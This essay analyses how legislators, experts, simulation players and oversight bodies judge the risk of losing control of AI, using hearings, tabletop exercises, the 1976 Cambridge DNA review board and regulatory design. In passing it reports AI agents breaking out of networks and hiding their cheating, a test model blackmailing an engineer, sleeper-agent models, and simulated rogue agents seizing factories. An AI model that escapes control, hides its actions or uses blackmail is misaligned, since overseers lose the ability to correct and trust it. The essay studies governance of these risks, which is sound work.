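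Elimu Kajunju, an AI governance lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know what its agents might do. This is a better argument that a company was reckless than that it acted with intent, because a company can know that agents sometimes break out without knowing that one is inside a particular firm's network.

Lawyers thus disagreed about liability, much as AI researchers disagree about catastrophe. Kajunju's argument depends on a technical fact, because whether the fifth incident was foreseeable depends on how closely it resembled the first four.

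### China and remedies

Several senators asked what would happen if the United States slowed down and China did not. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, both Republicans, stressed the need to compete. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said policymakers were caught "between a rock and a hard place". Gallego, also a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked in its economy.

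Ernst objected that American restraint might not reduce the danger, so a senator could side with her and still accept everything Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo said about the danger itself. Gallego's reply rested on a judgment about Chinese politics, and none of the five witnesses held a job that suggested expertise in China. Kokotajlo argued that devoting fewer resources to improving AI could also slow Chinese progress, but his argument, too, depends partly on how Chinese companies and officials would react.

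The senators differed on regulation, mostly along party lines. Roll Call reports that Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards and reviews, while most Republicans stayed closer to President Trump, who had urged restraint in regulating AI. Hawley, unlike much of his party, wanted new regulation.

The witnesses' proposals mostly followed their occupations. Hobbhahn wanted independent researchers to have the same access as employees so they could test models throughout development. Ohm wanted people harmed by an agent's cyberattack to be able to sue the developer. Gaudette asked for better sharing of security information and a clear federal contact during attacks. Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, tests models, so his proposal would create demand for organisations like it. The proposal could still be right, but this is a reason to get a second opinion.

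Kokotajlo's most drastic suggestion was to cut the share of computing power that companies use for AI research and development to, for example, 10%. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of theirs for this. He also wanted companies to disclose much more about their incidents, since OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several.

People with very different backgrounds wanted similar things on disclosure. Senator Andy Kim worried that policymakers did not know how many incidents there had been, because companies may never report many of them. Senator Ashley Moody asked about incident reporting. Painter's written testimony, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), began by stressing that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done. Legislators can require companies to report break-ins without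 first agreeing on the probability of extinction.

### Researchers and company representatives in New York

Five days later, the New York City Council questioned former laboratory researchers and current company staff at a hearing on ten AI bills. All 51 members sat as one committee for the first time since 2022.

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said that on the current path it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control". Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three" (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*). Kokotajlo also testified. According to *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sent policy staff, who could not put a number on the worst-case risk.

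Affiliation seems to explain this difference, but the two groups also differed in other ways. The former employees were researchers, while the company representatives worked on policy and may have had much less technical training. Coxon had resigned while accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives, so he was unlikely to be typical of his former colleagues. Turner had left over a Pentagon contract.

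The company staff could also have had an honest reason for giving no figure, since there is no record of such disasters. Yet the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both given rough estimates, and Hawley's letter described the three people who put extinction above 10% as Anthropic researchers. People who work for a laboratory are evidently willing to name a number, but they might avoid doing so when they speak on its behalf to a body that is considering ten bills, because a high figure makes regulation more likely and a low one could look terrible after an accident.

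A fairer test would be to ask current and former research and policy staff the same written question and keep their names secret. If current researchers gave much lower odds than former ones, the likely explanation would be employment or the reasons people leave. If most current and most former policy staff left the answer blank, their role or training would be the more likely explanation.

The two hearings, in Washington and New York, are not independent evidence either, because Kokotajlo gave the same warning at both. He said that AI safety was more like psychology than engineering, and that companies might mistake "duct tape" for a real solution.

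### What legislators had already heard

Hawley and Blumenthal had encountered the subject before 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-108*, lists both among the five senators present at a hearing on 25 July 2023. The witnesses were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was meant to be a handful of quotations about existential risk, but there were so many that it became a partial transcript.

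Senators who have spent three years questioning AI researchers are not typical of non-technical people, because they may know more about loss of control than an engineer whose work has never involved it. Most members of the New York council had presumably spent much less time questioning such researchers.

At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a scene from *The Matrix*, which he described as humanity's last survivors fighting "a rogue AI army" (U.S. Congress, 2025, official transcript). Representative Neal Dunn asked about an Anthropic test in which a model tried to blackmail an engineer, and about "sleeper agents", models that behave normally for months before changing. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger thezvi treats the hearing as progress despite what he sees as an obsession with beating China.

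A film is a vivid example that can distort people's sense of what is likely, though Krishnamoorthi may have used it deliberately to hold the audience's attention. His policy did not depend on it. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes him as saying that AI, whether American or Chinese, should not be released "until we know it's safe". Like Hawley's rule, this policy doesn't require legislators to estimate the odds, but unlike Hawley's, it takes effect before anything goes wrong, so someone has to decide what counts as knowing that AI is safe. Before the Challenger launch, NASA's managers put the burden of proof on the engineers who wanted to stop it.

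On 23 September 2026, a week before the "Rogue AI" hearing, Representative Ro Khanna led a House hearing on AI governance. Miriam Vogel, chief executive of EqualAI, urged companies to manage AI risks throughout a system's life. Revell (2026) reports in *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel* that she cited simulations in which ordinary uses of AI agents escalated into crises. Someone who expects failures to start that way will look for them in offices and hospitals as well as in laboratories.

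### Who gets invited

Legislators choose their witnesses, so a witness list partly reflects what they already think. For *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You collected data on 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional committee hearings from 1960 to 2018. They found that partisan considerations can affect how much information committees seek from outsiders and which outsiders they ask. They also found that different types of witness provided different amounts of analysis.

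LaCasse reports that the witnesses at the "Rogue AI" hearing mostly agreed that AI systems will advance beyond their developers' ability to control them. AI researchers as a whole are far more divided, so a senator who took the panel as a sample of technical opinion would wrongly conclude that experts nearly all agree. A committee can reasonably choose such a panel to understand a particular danger, but the hearing is then a poor guide to how many experts believe in that danger.

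Some important people were absent. Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined, and OpenAI said the invitation arrived only on the Friday before the hearing. SpaceXAI did not attend the New York hearing despite a subpoena. At a House hearing on AI security in June 2026, a Democratic member thanked the witnesses from business and civil society but said that oversight requires hearing directly from the officials responsible (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Those officials would have to respond to a real loss of control, so their answers might have been more useful than another estimate of its probability.

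Legislators also learn a good deal in private, where they can admit to being confused about how models learn without being on camera. OpenAI said it had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in the weeks before the "Rogue AI" hearing. Stan (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that Senator Sanders planned a briefing for 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident.

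The questions legislators ask in public are a poor test of what they know. Members have only a few minutes each, and some use them to state a position or to get a witness to say something useful on the record. Lawyers often ask questions they already know the answer to. A senator who asks only about liability may understand how the agents hid their cheating, and one who asks a sharp technical question may be reading it from an aide's note. News reports are an even poorer test, because journalists pick out the most striking exchanges.

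### Experiments with legislators

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers decide what each legislator sees. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff, who helped survey US state legislators about AI, also ran a field experiment with 7,355 of them. They sent emails about AI policy and tracked whether legislators followed links to learn more. Each email contained a story, expert information or neither. Stories engaged legislators about as well as expert information did, even on a technical subject.

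Opening a link shows interest rather than agreement, so the experiment didn't measure which kind of message would change a vote. It does suggest that a story helps a specialist get heard. Kokotajlo used one when he compared METR's restricted investigation to being invited to Jurassic Park to look into one death and forbidden to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs.

Legislators who pay attention to evidence can still misread it. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Martin Baekgaard and colleagues showed 954 Danish politicians user satisfaction figures for two service providers and asked which had performed better. Some politicians saw neutral labels. Others were told that one provider was public and the other private, a subject on which Danish politicians have strong opinions. Those in the second group were more likely to misread the figures when the correct answer went against their beliefs.

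Baekgaard and colleagues expected more evidence to weaken this bias, but politicians' existing attitudes influenced them more when they received more evidence. If the same is true of AI, hearing from more expert witnesses might harden senators' opinions instead of correcting them.

Legislators may not interpret evidence to suit their party on every question about AI. Left and right have long disagreed over whether services should be public or private, whereas the American state legislators surveyed in 2021 divided by party over regulating AI but hardly at all over its risks. Legislators may therefore be fairly open-minded about evidence of how an agent escaped, but interpret evidence about whether a new law would help in whatever way suits their party.

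## How mixed groups decide in simulated crises and citizens' panels

In a tabletop exercise, people with different training play officials responding to an invented crisis. Unlike legislators and specialists at a hearing, they have to agree on a recommendation, usually within a few hours. Citizens' panels take longer, and in them lay people hear evidence, question experts and make recommendations, which occasionally become law. Both show what people decide after discussion, but to tell whether the discussion changed anyone's judgment, researchers also need to know what participants thought beforehand.

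### A cyberattack by an unknown attacker

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran a simulated crisis called "Robot Insurgency" four times with different people. In each two-hour exercise, 11 to 14 participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025).

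In the first round, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible, but the participants have to advise the president. In the second round, set a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have started taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

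In every exercise, participants' choices depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. Participants saw these responses as incompatible because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

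A small difference in opinion about the culprit could therefore lead to opposite policies. Suppose that wrongly confronting China would do three times as much damage as wrongly asking for its help. Officials should then ask for help unless they are more than 75% sure that China was responsible. An official who is 70% sure would ask for help, while one who is 80% sure would confront China. A security specialist may be better at judging how likely it is that China was responsible, but a diplomat is probably better at judging how much more damage a wrongful confrontation would do.

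Participants also looked for steps that would help no matter who was responsible for the attack, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. They said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action, which is dangerous when they are also unsure whom to act against.

In the second round, every group wanted to attack the rogue agents, but nobody was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some participants thought members of the public might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

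### Who took part

RAND counted 50 participants in the four exercises: seven current or former senior officials, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. RAND deliberately mixed policymakers who were technical experts on AI with others who were not, because both might have to respond to a real crisis. But Smith and colleagues do not give the number of technical participants or report results by background.

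RAND does report how many groups raised some of the ideas. All four wanted international cooperation, including with China, against a rogue agent. Only one pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the communications network everyone planned to use. RAND doesn't identify that group, which could have been the one whose 11 members all came from government, the one in which nine of the 12 members were junior analysts, or either of the other two. Even if RAND had identified it, readers would know its members' jobs but not necessarily their technical training.

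The exercises also provide little evidence about whether discussion changed minds. At the end, the facilitator asked participants to reconsider their first decisions, but by then they knew who had carried out the attack. They could have changed their minds because of that information rather than one another's arguments.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a similar exercise in Washington that April. Participants played US agencies and foreign governments and interpreted ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. Peter Huang, who took part, said there was "no plan, no manual" for such a crisis. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who co-hosted the exercise, found a similar complaint in the 2026 survey of national security practitioners. The report's account is general and does not separate participants by training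 either.

### Players with different training

A longer series of games provides some direct evidence on training. In Intelligence Rising, teams play the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies, competing to develop AI that would transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and where to direct its research, and it can keep either choice secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. When a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI, another roll helps determine whether the system is safe.

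*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on three facilitators' memories of 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had eight to 12 players. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so.

The facilitators noticed that players with technical AI backgrounds often concentrated on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while players from policy or business paid more attention to governance or markets. One would expect this if training affects which part of a problem people notice first. However, this was the facilitators' impression rather than a count, and they had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. If technical players also tended to join the company teams, their roles could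 explain part of the pattern. The facilitators do not say that either group made better decisions.

No team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although many players knew of such concerns from their backgrounds. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy it a chance to delay. Company teams often told governments that safety was important while neglecting it themselves. Some groups did pause development earlier, and their games often ended better.

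The game's designers created the players' roles, which weakens the apparent evidence that roles matter more than training. Each team has conditions for victory, so a team that delays may lose to a rival, but players face no consequences outside the game for deploying an unsafe system. A real executive would face both rivals and the consequences of deployment. The refusals to delay therefore show how strongly competition can influence informed people, but they don't measure how often real companies would deploy a system they thought unsafe.

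Role-playing is also limited because an engineer playing a president shows how that engineer thinks presidents behave, which may be quite different from how presidents reason. Most players came from the United States and Europe and were more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. Even American players had trouble switching from a president of one party to a president of the other.

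### How designers influence the outcome

Early in the games, players tended to worry about privacy, disinformation and bias. Later they worried more about catastrophe, but they were responding to a story that had been heading towards one. One purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and its designers made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality so that players would consider rapid progress. The real pace turned out to be surprisingly close to the game's. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that playing can change people's beliefs a great deal, but this again rests on what facilitators saw during and just after the games.

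The facilitators changed their minds too, becoming much more worried that a race to develop AI could start a war, and more willing to accept China winning such a race if Western countries kept their autonomy. But they had designed the game and decided what happened in it, so the change may partly reflect their own assumptions. They acknowledge this, and that the three of them are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation.

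Scenario writers can also remove the hardest part of a decision by telling participants what caused the incident. In RAND's second round, participants knew that AI agents had caused the attack, whereas OpenAI's staff had no such certainty when they investigated their first alert in June 2026. RAND's exercise therefore tests how people respond to a confirmed loss of control better than it tests whether they would recognise one. The Institute for Security and Technology's scenario was more realistic in this respect because its intelligence was ambiguous.

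The small number of groups is also a problem, because a group that makes one decision together supplies only one result, however many people are in it. If groups of engineers would order a shutdown 80% of the time and groups of officials 50% of the time, researchers would need about 39 groups of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 12 people per group, that is more than 900 participants. RAND had four groups, all designed to be mixed.

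### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a group of residents to help settle a real dispute about a new technology. Biologists had recently learned to make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Some feared they might create a dangerous microbe that would escape. Many biologists put off the riskiest experiments in 1974, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions.

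The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, turned these precautions into guidelines. Scheffler (2025) explains in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that the guidelines ranked experiments by hazard and relied on physical and biological containment. Physical containment ranged from ordinary P1 laboratories to highly secure P4 ones. Biological containment meant using strains of bacteria or viruses that were unlikely to spread to people.

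Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge. Several of its biologists objected, and after a local newspaper reported the dispute, Mayor Alfred Vellucci called public hearings. Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), a podcast episode from the Science History Institute, includes recordings of the hearings. Vellucci asked the scientists to guarantee "zero risk of danger", which nobody could honestly do. Mark Ptashne, a Harvard molecular biologist, answered that the risks were smaller than those of crossing the street.

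Another councillor, David Clem, decided that he could not evaluate the scientific risk, so he looked instead at how the scientists had written their rules. He objected that people with an interest in promoting the research were also regulating it, an argument he could make without knowing any biology. His objection was a good reason to want an independent review, but it did not show that the rules were too weak, because people with a conflict of interest can still write good rules.

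Vellucci proposed a two-year ban on all recombinant DNA research in the city. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council instead voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, those requiring P3 or P4 laboratories. It also voted to create the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

James Sullivan, the city manager, chose the board's members. His letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976) explained why he had rejected two other kinds of board. He thought that if supporters and opponents of the research sat with neutral citizens, the two sides would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. He decided against a board of scientists because scientists were already divided and it would be hard to find any without preconceived views. He also worried about letting scientists with an interest in the experiments control them.

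He appointed residents from different parts of the city, including a former mayor who was a businessman, a former councillor, a nun who worked for a hospital, and a woman active in neighbourhood organisations. The board also had the city's health commissioner, an infectious disease doctor, a public health nurse and a structural engineer. Cambridge Day reports that none of the members had experience of biology research. They were lay people in genetics, but several had professional training that would help them judge an outbreak of disease or the design of a building.

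The board members were not all neutral, either. Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University academic, was sympathetic to Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that had criticised the Asilomar process. Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* and the later history *A Controversy On Tape* say the board had nine members, while Distillations and Cambridge Day say it had seven.

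The city gave the board two months, but the board met twice a week for about four. The city meanwhile extended its moratorium for another three months. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. Members cross-examined experts on both sides. They wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted to go ahead.

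### How the board changed the scientists' rules

The board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additions. Most of its recommendations became law on 7 February 1977, when the Cambridge city council voted 9–0 for the *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977).

Some of the additions were technical. P3 experiments had to use a host organism and carrier that met at least the second level of biological containment, and the city banned anything that required stricter precautions. Laboratories had to test the organisms they created for resistance to common antibiotics and try to detect whether organisms from the experiments were surviving in their workers, including in the gut.

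Other additions dealt with coverage and enforcement. The ordinance covered everyone in the city, whereas the NIH guidelines covered only research that the agency funded. Laboratories had to train all their staff and report unusual illnesses among them. Each institution's safety committee needed a technician and an outside member of the community, and a new city committee would inspect laboratories. The city could fine violators $200 a day and close their laboratories.

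The board thus accepted most of the scientists' judgment about which experiments were dangerous and what would contain them, but trusted them less to supervise themselves. Its members had no research grants to protect. According to Scheffler, the board reported that the possible loss of funding or researchers "was never an issue in the deliberations". This kept self-interest out of the decision, but it also meant the board gave no weight to a real drawback of a ban.

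The Harvard Crimson reported at the time that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, who disagreed about the research, were both impressed by the board. Wald said it had "exercised sober judgement". The molecular biologist Jonathan King, who had testified against the laboratory, recalls that he and others thought the controls were a little too lax.

### Whether the board judged well

Later evidence mostly supported the decision to let the research continue. Scientists developed weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory and tried some of the riskier experiments in a P4 laboratory, with reassuring results. The NIH relaxed its guidelines so much that Harvard no longer needed its P3 laboratory and turned it into offices. But one good outcome is weak evidence of good judgment, since the board could have reasoned just as well and been unlucky.

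People who know how a workplace operates can spot a likely failure without understanding the science behind it, and the residents were right to worry about carelessness. At the hearings, King said that his laboratory poured salmonella down the drain. When Clem asked Ptashne what he would do if he created a dangerous organism, Vellucci called out, "Don't put it in the sewer." In June 1982 a technician at the biotechnology company Biogen poured five gallons of genetically engineered bacteria down a sink in Cambridge. Biogen said the bacteria were not dangerous, but its president had to take water samples from nearby sewers and answer city officials' questions.

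Citizens' panels can also overlook failures that nobody asks them to consider. The geneticist George Church, who worked on recombinant DNA at Harvard from the beginning, says the debate was almost entirely about accidents and ignored deliberate misuse, such as bioterrorism. The city had asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health, and the board treated wider philosophical questions as outside its task. Its members could have judged the evidence very well and still missed a danger that the experts had also neglected.

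The rules did not drive the industry away. *The Cambridge Model* (Lipson, 2003) describes the board and the city's safety committee as more tolerant and accommodating when Biogen proposed a commercial laboratory in 1980. They recommended new safeguards and a system of permits. Biogen's officials said the established review process was part of the city's appeal. As a city health official, Lipson had reason to be proud of the system, but Scheffler, a historian at MIT, also concludes that local regulation helped biotechnology companies by making their surroundings more predictable.

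### Whether deliberation changed minds

The council went from a 5–4 vote for a moratorium to a 9–0 vote to allow the research under strict rules, and even Vellucci voted in favour. The two votes were on different questions, so the shift does not by itself show that the board's work persuaded the councillors. A councillor who was just as worried in February as in July could support the ordinance because it imposed restrictions that the city had not had before.

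It is even harder to tell whether or why the board members changed their minds, because there is no record of a survey of their opinions before they started. They may have become less worried as they learned more. According to Cambridge Day, the scientists who favoured the research also had the more polished argument and the existing data on their side, and the board may have responded to both. One member compared reaching the final decision to a trial in which jurors wear one another out, so agreement may have come partly from exhaustion.

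The board was unanimous, whereas months of discussion in the Persuasion Tournament hardly changed forecasts of catastrophe. This may be because the forecasters had to state a probability, while the board had to write rules. Board members could have disagreed about how likely an escape was and still supported training laboratory staff and monitoring their health.

A panel on losing control of AI might find that harder. The Cambridge board started with detailed guidelines based on an agreement among leading scientists, and it could adopt most of them, but AI researchers are more divided about the danger. A panel might still agree on incident reporting or independent testing, as many of the senators and witnesses in Washington did, without settling how likely a catastrophe is.

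A deliberative poll could measure how discussion affects people's judgments. Organisers survey a representative sample, give participants balanced information, let them question experts and talk in small groups, and then repeat the survey. To compare technical and non-technical decision makers, organisers could recruit engineers and officials and randomly assign them to mixed or separate groups. Some participants would read the same material without discussing it, to separate the effect of discussion from the effect of reading.

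The survey would need separate questions about how likely people think a loss of control is and how much risk they would accept, because talking to engineers might change officials' answers to the first but not the second.

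## Whom to appoint to an oversight body

A government that wants a public body to test AI systems, license them or investigate their failures has to decide who will run it. It can give technical specialists a majority, appoint a board of generalists and hire specialists to advise it, reserve some seats for lay people, or have experts estimate the risk and accountable officials decide whether to accept it. Nobody has compared these four designs for AI oversight, so the evidence comes from bodies that oversee medicines, aircraft and genetic research, and from the short records of government AI bodies set up since 2023.

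### How much variety is worth

Specialists with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, and a formula shows how much accuracy a panel loses as a result. Suppose each of n members estimates a risk. Each estimate has a variance of s², which measures how widely the errors spread, and any two members' errors have a correlation of r. The variance of the panel's average is then:

s² × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

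If nine members' errors are unrelated, the variance falls to 0.11s². If the correlation is 0.2, it falls to 0.29s², and if the correlation is 0.6, it falls only to 0.64s². Adding more members hardly helps in the last case, because the variance cannot fall below 0.6s². Two people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 do slightly better than nine whose errors have a correlation of 0.6.

The members of a varied panel may be less accurate individually. With nine members and these correlations, the varied panel is still more accurate as a group unless its members' individual variance is more than about 2.2 times that of the other panel's members (0.64 divided by 0.29).

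A government can benefit from replacing only some members of an oversight body. Suppose three of nine engineers are replaced by three people from another field, and errors have a correlation of 0.6 within each field and 0.2 between fields. Let s² be the variance of one engineer's error. If the newcomers are as accurate as the engineers, the variance of the body's average error falls from 0.64s² to 0.47s², which is half the reduction from having all nine members come from different fields. Even if the newcomers' variance is twice as large, it falls to 0.58s².

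Nobody has measured these correlations for judgments about AI, so the figures are only illustrations. The formula also does not show that the newcomers should be lay people. A model builder, a network security specialist and a risk analyst might make very different mistakes, while three lay people who follow the same news might make similar ones.

Adding members to a panel does not reduce a bias they all share. If everyone estimates a 5% risk at 3%, the average is 3% whether the panel has nine members or ninety. Averaging also does not help a panel decide how much risk to accept, because members who would tolerate different levels of risk are not making errors that could cancel out.

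### A technical majority

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the clearest current example of a body dominated by specialists. In mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

Generalists are more prominent at the top of the AI Security Institute. Jade Leung, who previously led OpenAI's governance team, became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By the end of November the directors were Henry de Zoete, a former political adviser and entrepreneur, and Nate Burnikell. Both signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

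The AI Security Institute (AISI) has had to go outside the civil service's standard pay framework for digital staff to hire such people. A job advertisement from mid-2026, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, gives a salary range of £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level, £71,525 is basic salary and £73,475 is a "technical allowance". The government makes pension contributions only on the basic salary.

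Hiring speed matters as well as money. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) reports that leading AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying. The commission normally insists on fair and open competition, but it let AISI hire a small number of people without it. AISI had to keep to agreed types of role, put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews, and report on how it used the exceptions. The commission later allowed it more exceptions.

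AISI's hiring has apparently worked. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in advanced models before release and with attracting excellent staff despite paying less than private companies. The best argument for a technical majority is that it can find faults a developer has missed or would prefer not to mention. But hiring quickly from a few laboratories may also produce staff with similar blind spots, which technical interviews are unlikely to reveal.

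AISI also cannot force companies to give it models to test. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the two companies might not let AISI test their new models. Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month. Hiring better researchers would not solve this problem. Because AISI depends on the companies' goodwill, it also has a reason to avoid offending them, even if none of its staff has a financial interest in them.

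Parliament could give AISI legal powers, but companies might then share less with it informally. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

### Financial ties

The best evidence on whether experts' financial interests affect their decisions comes from the committees of physicians and scientists that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on medicines. Peter Lurie and colleagues studied 221 of these committees' meetings from 2001 to 2004 (JAMA, 2006). At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting participant disclosed a conflict of interest, but only 1% of committee members recused themselves. Lurie and colleagues found a weak relationship between some kinds of financial tie and how people voted. Excluding the votes of people with conflicts would have made most results less favourable to the drug, but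 would not have changed any majority.

*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Genevieve Pham-Kanter, 2014) uses more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial interest only in the company whose product was under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour compared with members with no ties, which would raise an even chance of a favourable vote to 60%. For members who sat on advisory boards for that company alone, the odds were nearly five times as high, which would raise an even chance to 83%.

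Suppose that three of nine committee members have this stronger kind of tie, and the other six are equally likely to vote either way. The company's chance of winning a majority then rises from 50% to about 77%. This doesn't contradict Lurie and colleagues, because few members had such ties and many votes were presumably not close.

The ties may not have caused the votes, since a company is likely to choose advisers who already think well of its products. Affiliation effects among toxicologists are hard to interpret for the same reason. The cause makes little difference to someone choosing a panel, because the company gets an advantage either way.

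Pham-Kanter also found that members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like members with no ties. By the same reasoning, a researcher who has worked for three AI laboratories may be safer to appoint than one who has worked for a single laboratory if the panel has to judge one company's model. This reasoning is weaker if the panel is writing rules for the whole industry, because all three laboratories may want those rules to be weak.

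### Rules on conflicts of interest

US criminal law bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their own financial interests, though agencies can waive this rule. Ethics rules generally bar new officials from cases involving a former employer for a year if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. In Britain, civil servants may need permission to take an outside job for up to two years after they leave. The European Union's AI Act requires members of its scientific panel to be independent of all AI providers and to publish their interests.

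Stricter conflict-of-interest rules make it harder to find experts. Congress limited the FDA's use of waivers in 2007, then removed the limits in 2012 after the agency had trouble filling committee seats. A ban on anyone who had worked for an AI laboratory would exclude several of AISI's leading staff. A ban on owning shares would exclude fewer experts, but could still deter a researcher whose shares are worth more than many years of a government salary.

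Even after selling their shares, a specialist who hopes to return to a laboratory in two years has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Restricting which jobs they can take after leaving government addresses this conflict of interest directly, but makes the role less attractive to the people AISI has tried hardest to recruit.

### Leaving the checks to the company

Governments can also avoid the cost of hiring specialists by letting the industry's own staff do the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long authorised employees of aircraft manufacturers to do much of its certification work. These employees are supposed to represent the FAA's interests, although the manufacturers pay them.

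Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. A 2020 report by the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee described a 2012 simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and called the result catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but investigators found no evidence that they had told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

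These employees had plenty of technical expertise, but the FAA did not receive what they knew. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, key FAA certification engineers did not know that Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development.

Even after the crashes, a committee of aviation experts appointed by the transportation secretary supported delegation. It concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and had contributed to the industry's excellent safety record. Congress kept delegation in a law passed that December, but gave the FAA more control over which company employees could act on its behalf and banned companies from interfering with them.

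*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for AI safety and security standards. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*), so he knows this model well. The SEC supervises the self-regulatory organisation for US stockbrokers and must approve most of its rules.

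An AI version would have access to the best technical knowledge and could update its standards quickly. But without a public regulator that could inspect its work and overrule it, the government would have even less control than the FAA had over Boeing. That regulator would need enough specialists of its own to notice when a report left something out.

### A generalist board with technical staff

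The US "Super Intelligence Force" is a board of senior generalists. President Trump announced on 4 October 2026 that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

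Clayton, Ferguson, Michael and Kupor all have law degrees. Clayton's first degree was in engineering, Michael was an executive at Uber, and Kupor was a managing partner at a venture capital firm. They have more experience with technology than most officials, but none is known for building or testing AI models.

The members of a board like this control intelligence, consumer protection, military technology and federal hiring, so once they agree on a response to an incident, they can carry out much of it themselves. This is an advantage over AISI's researchers, who can only advise.

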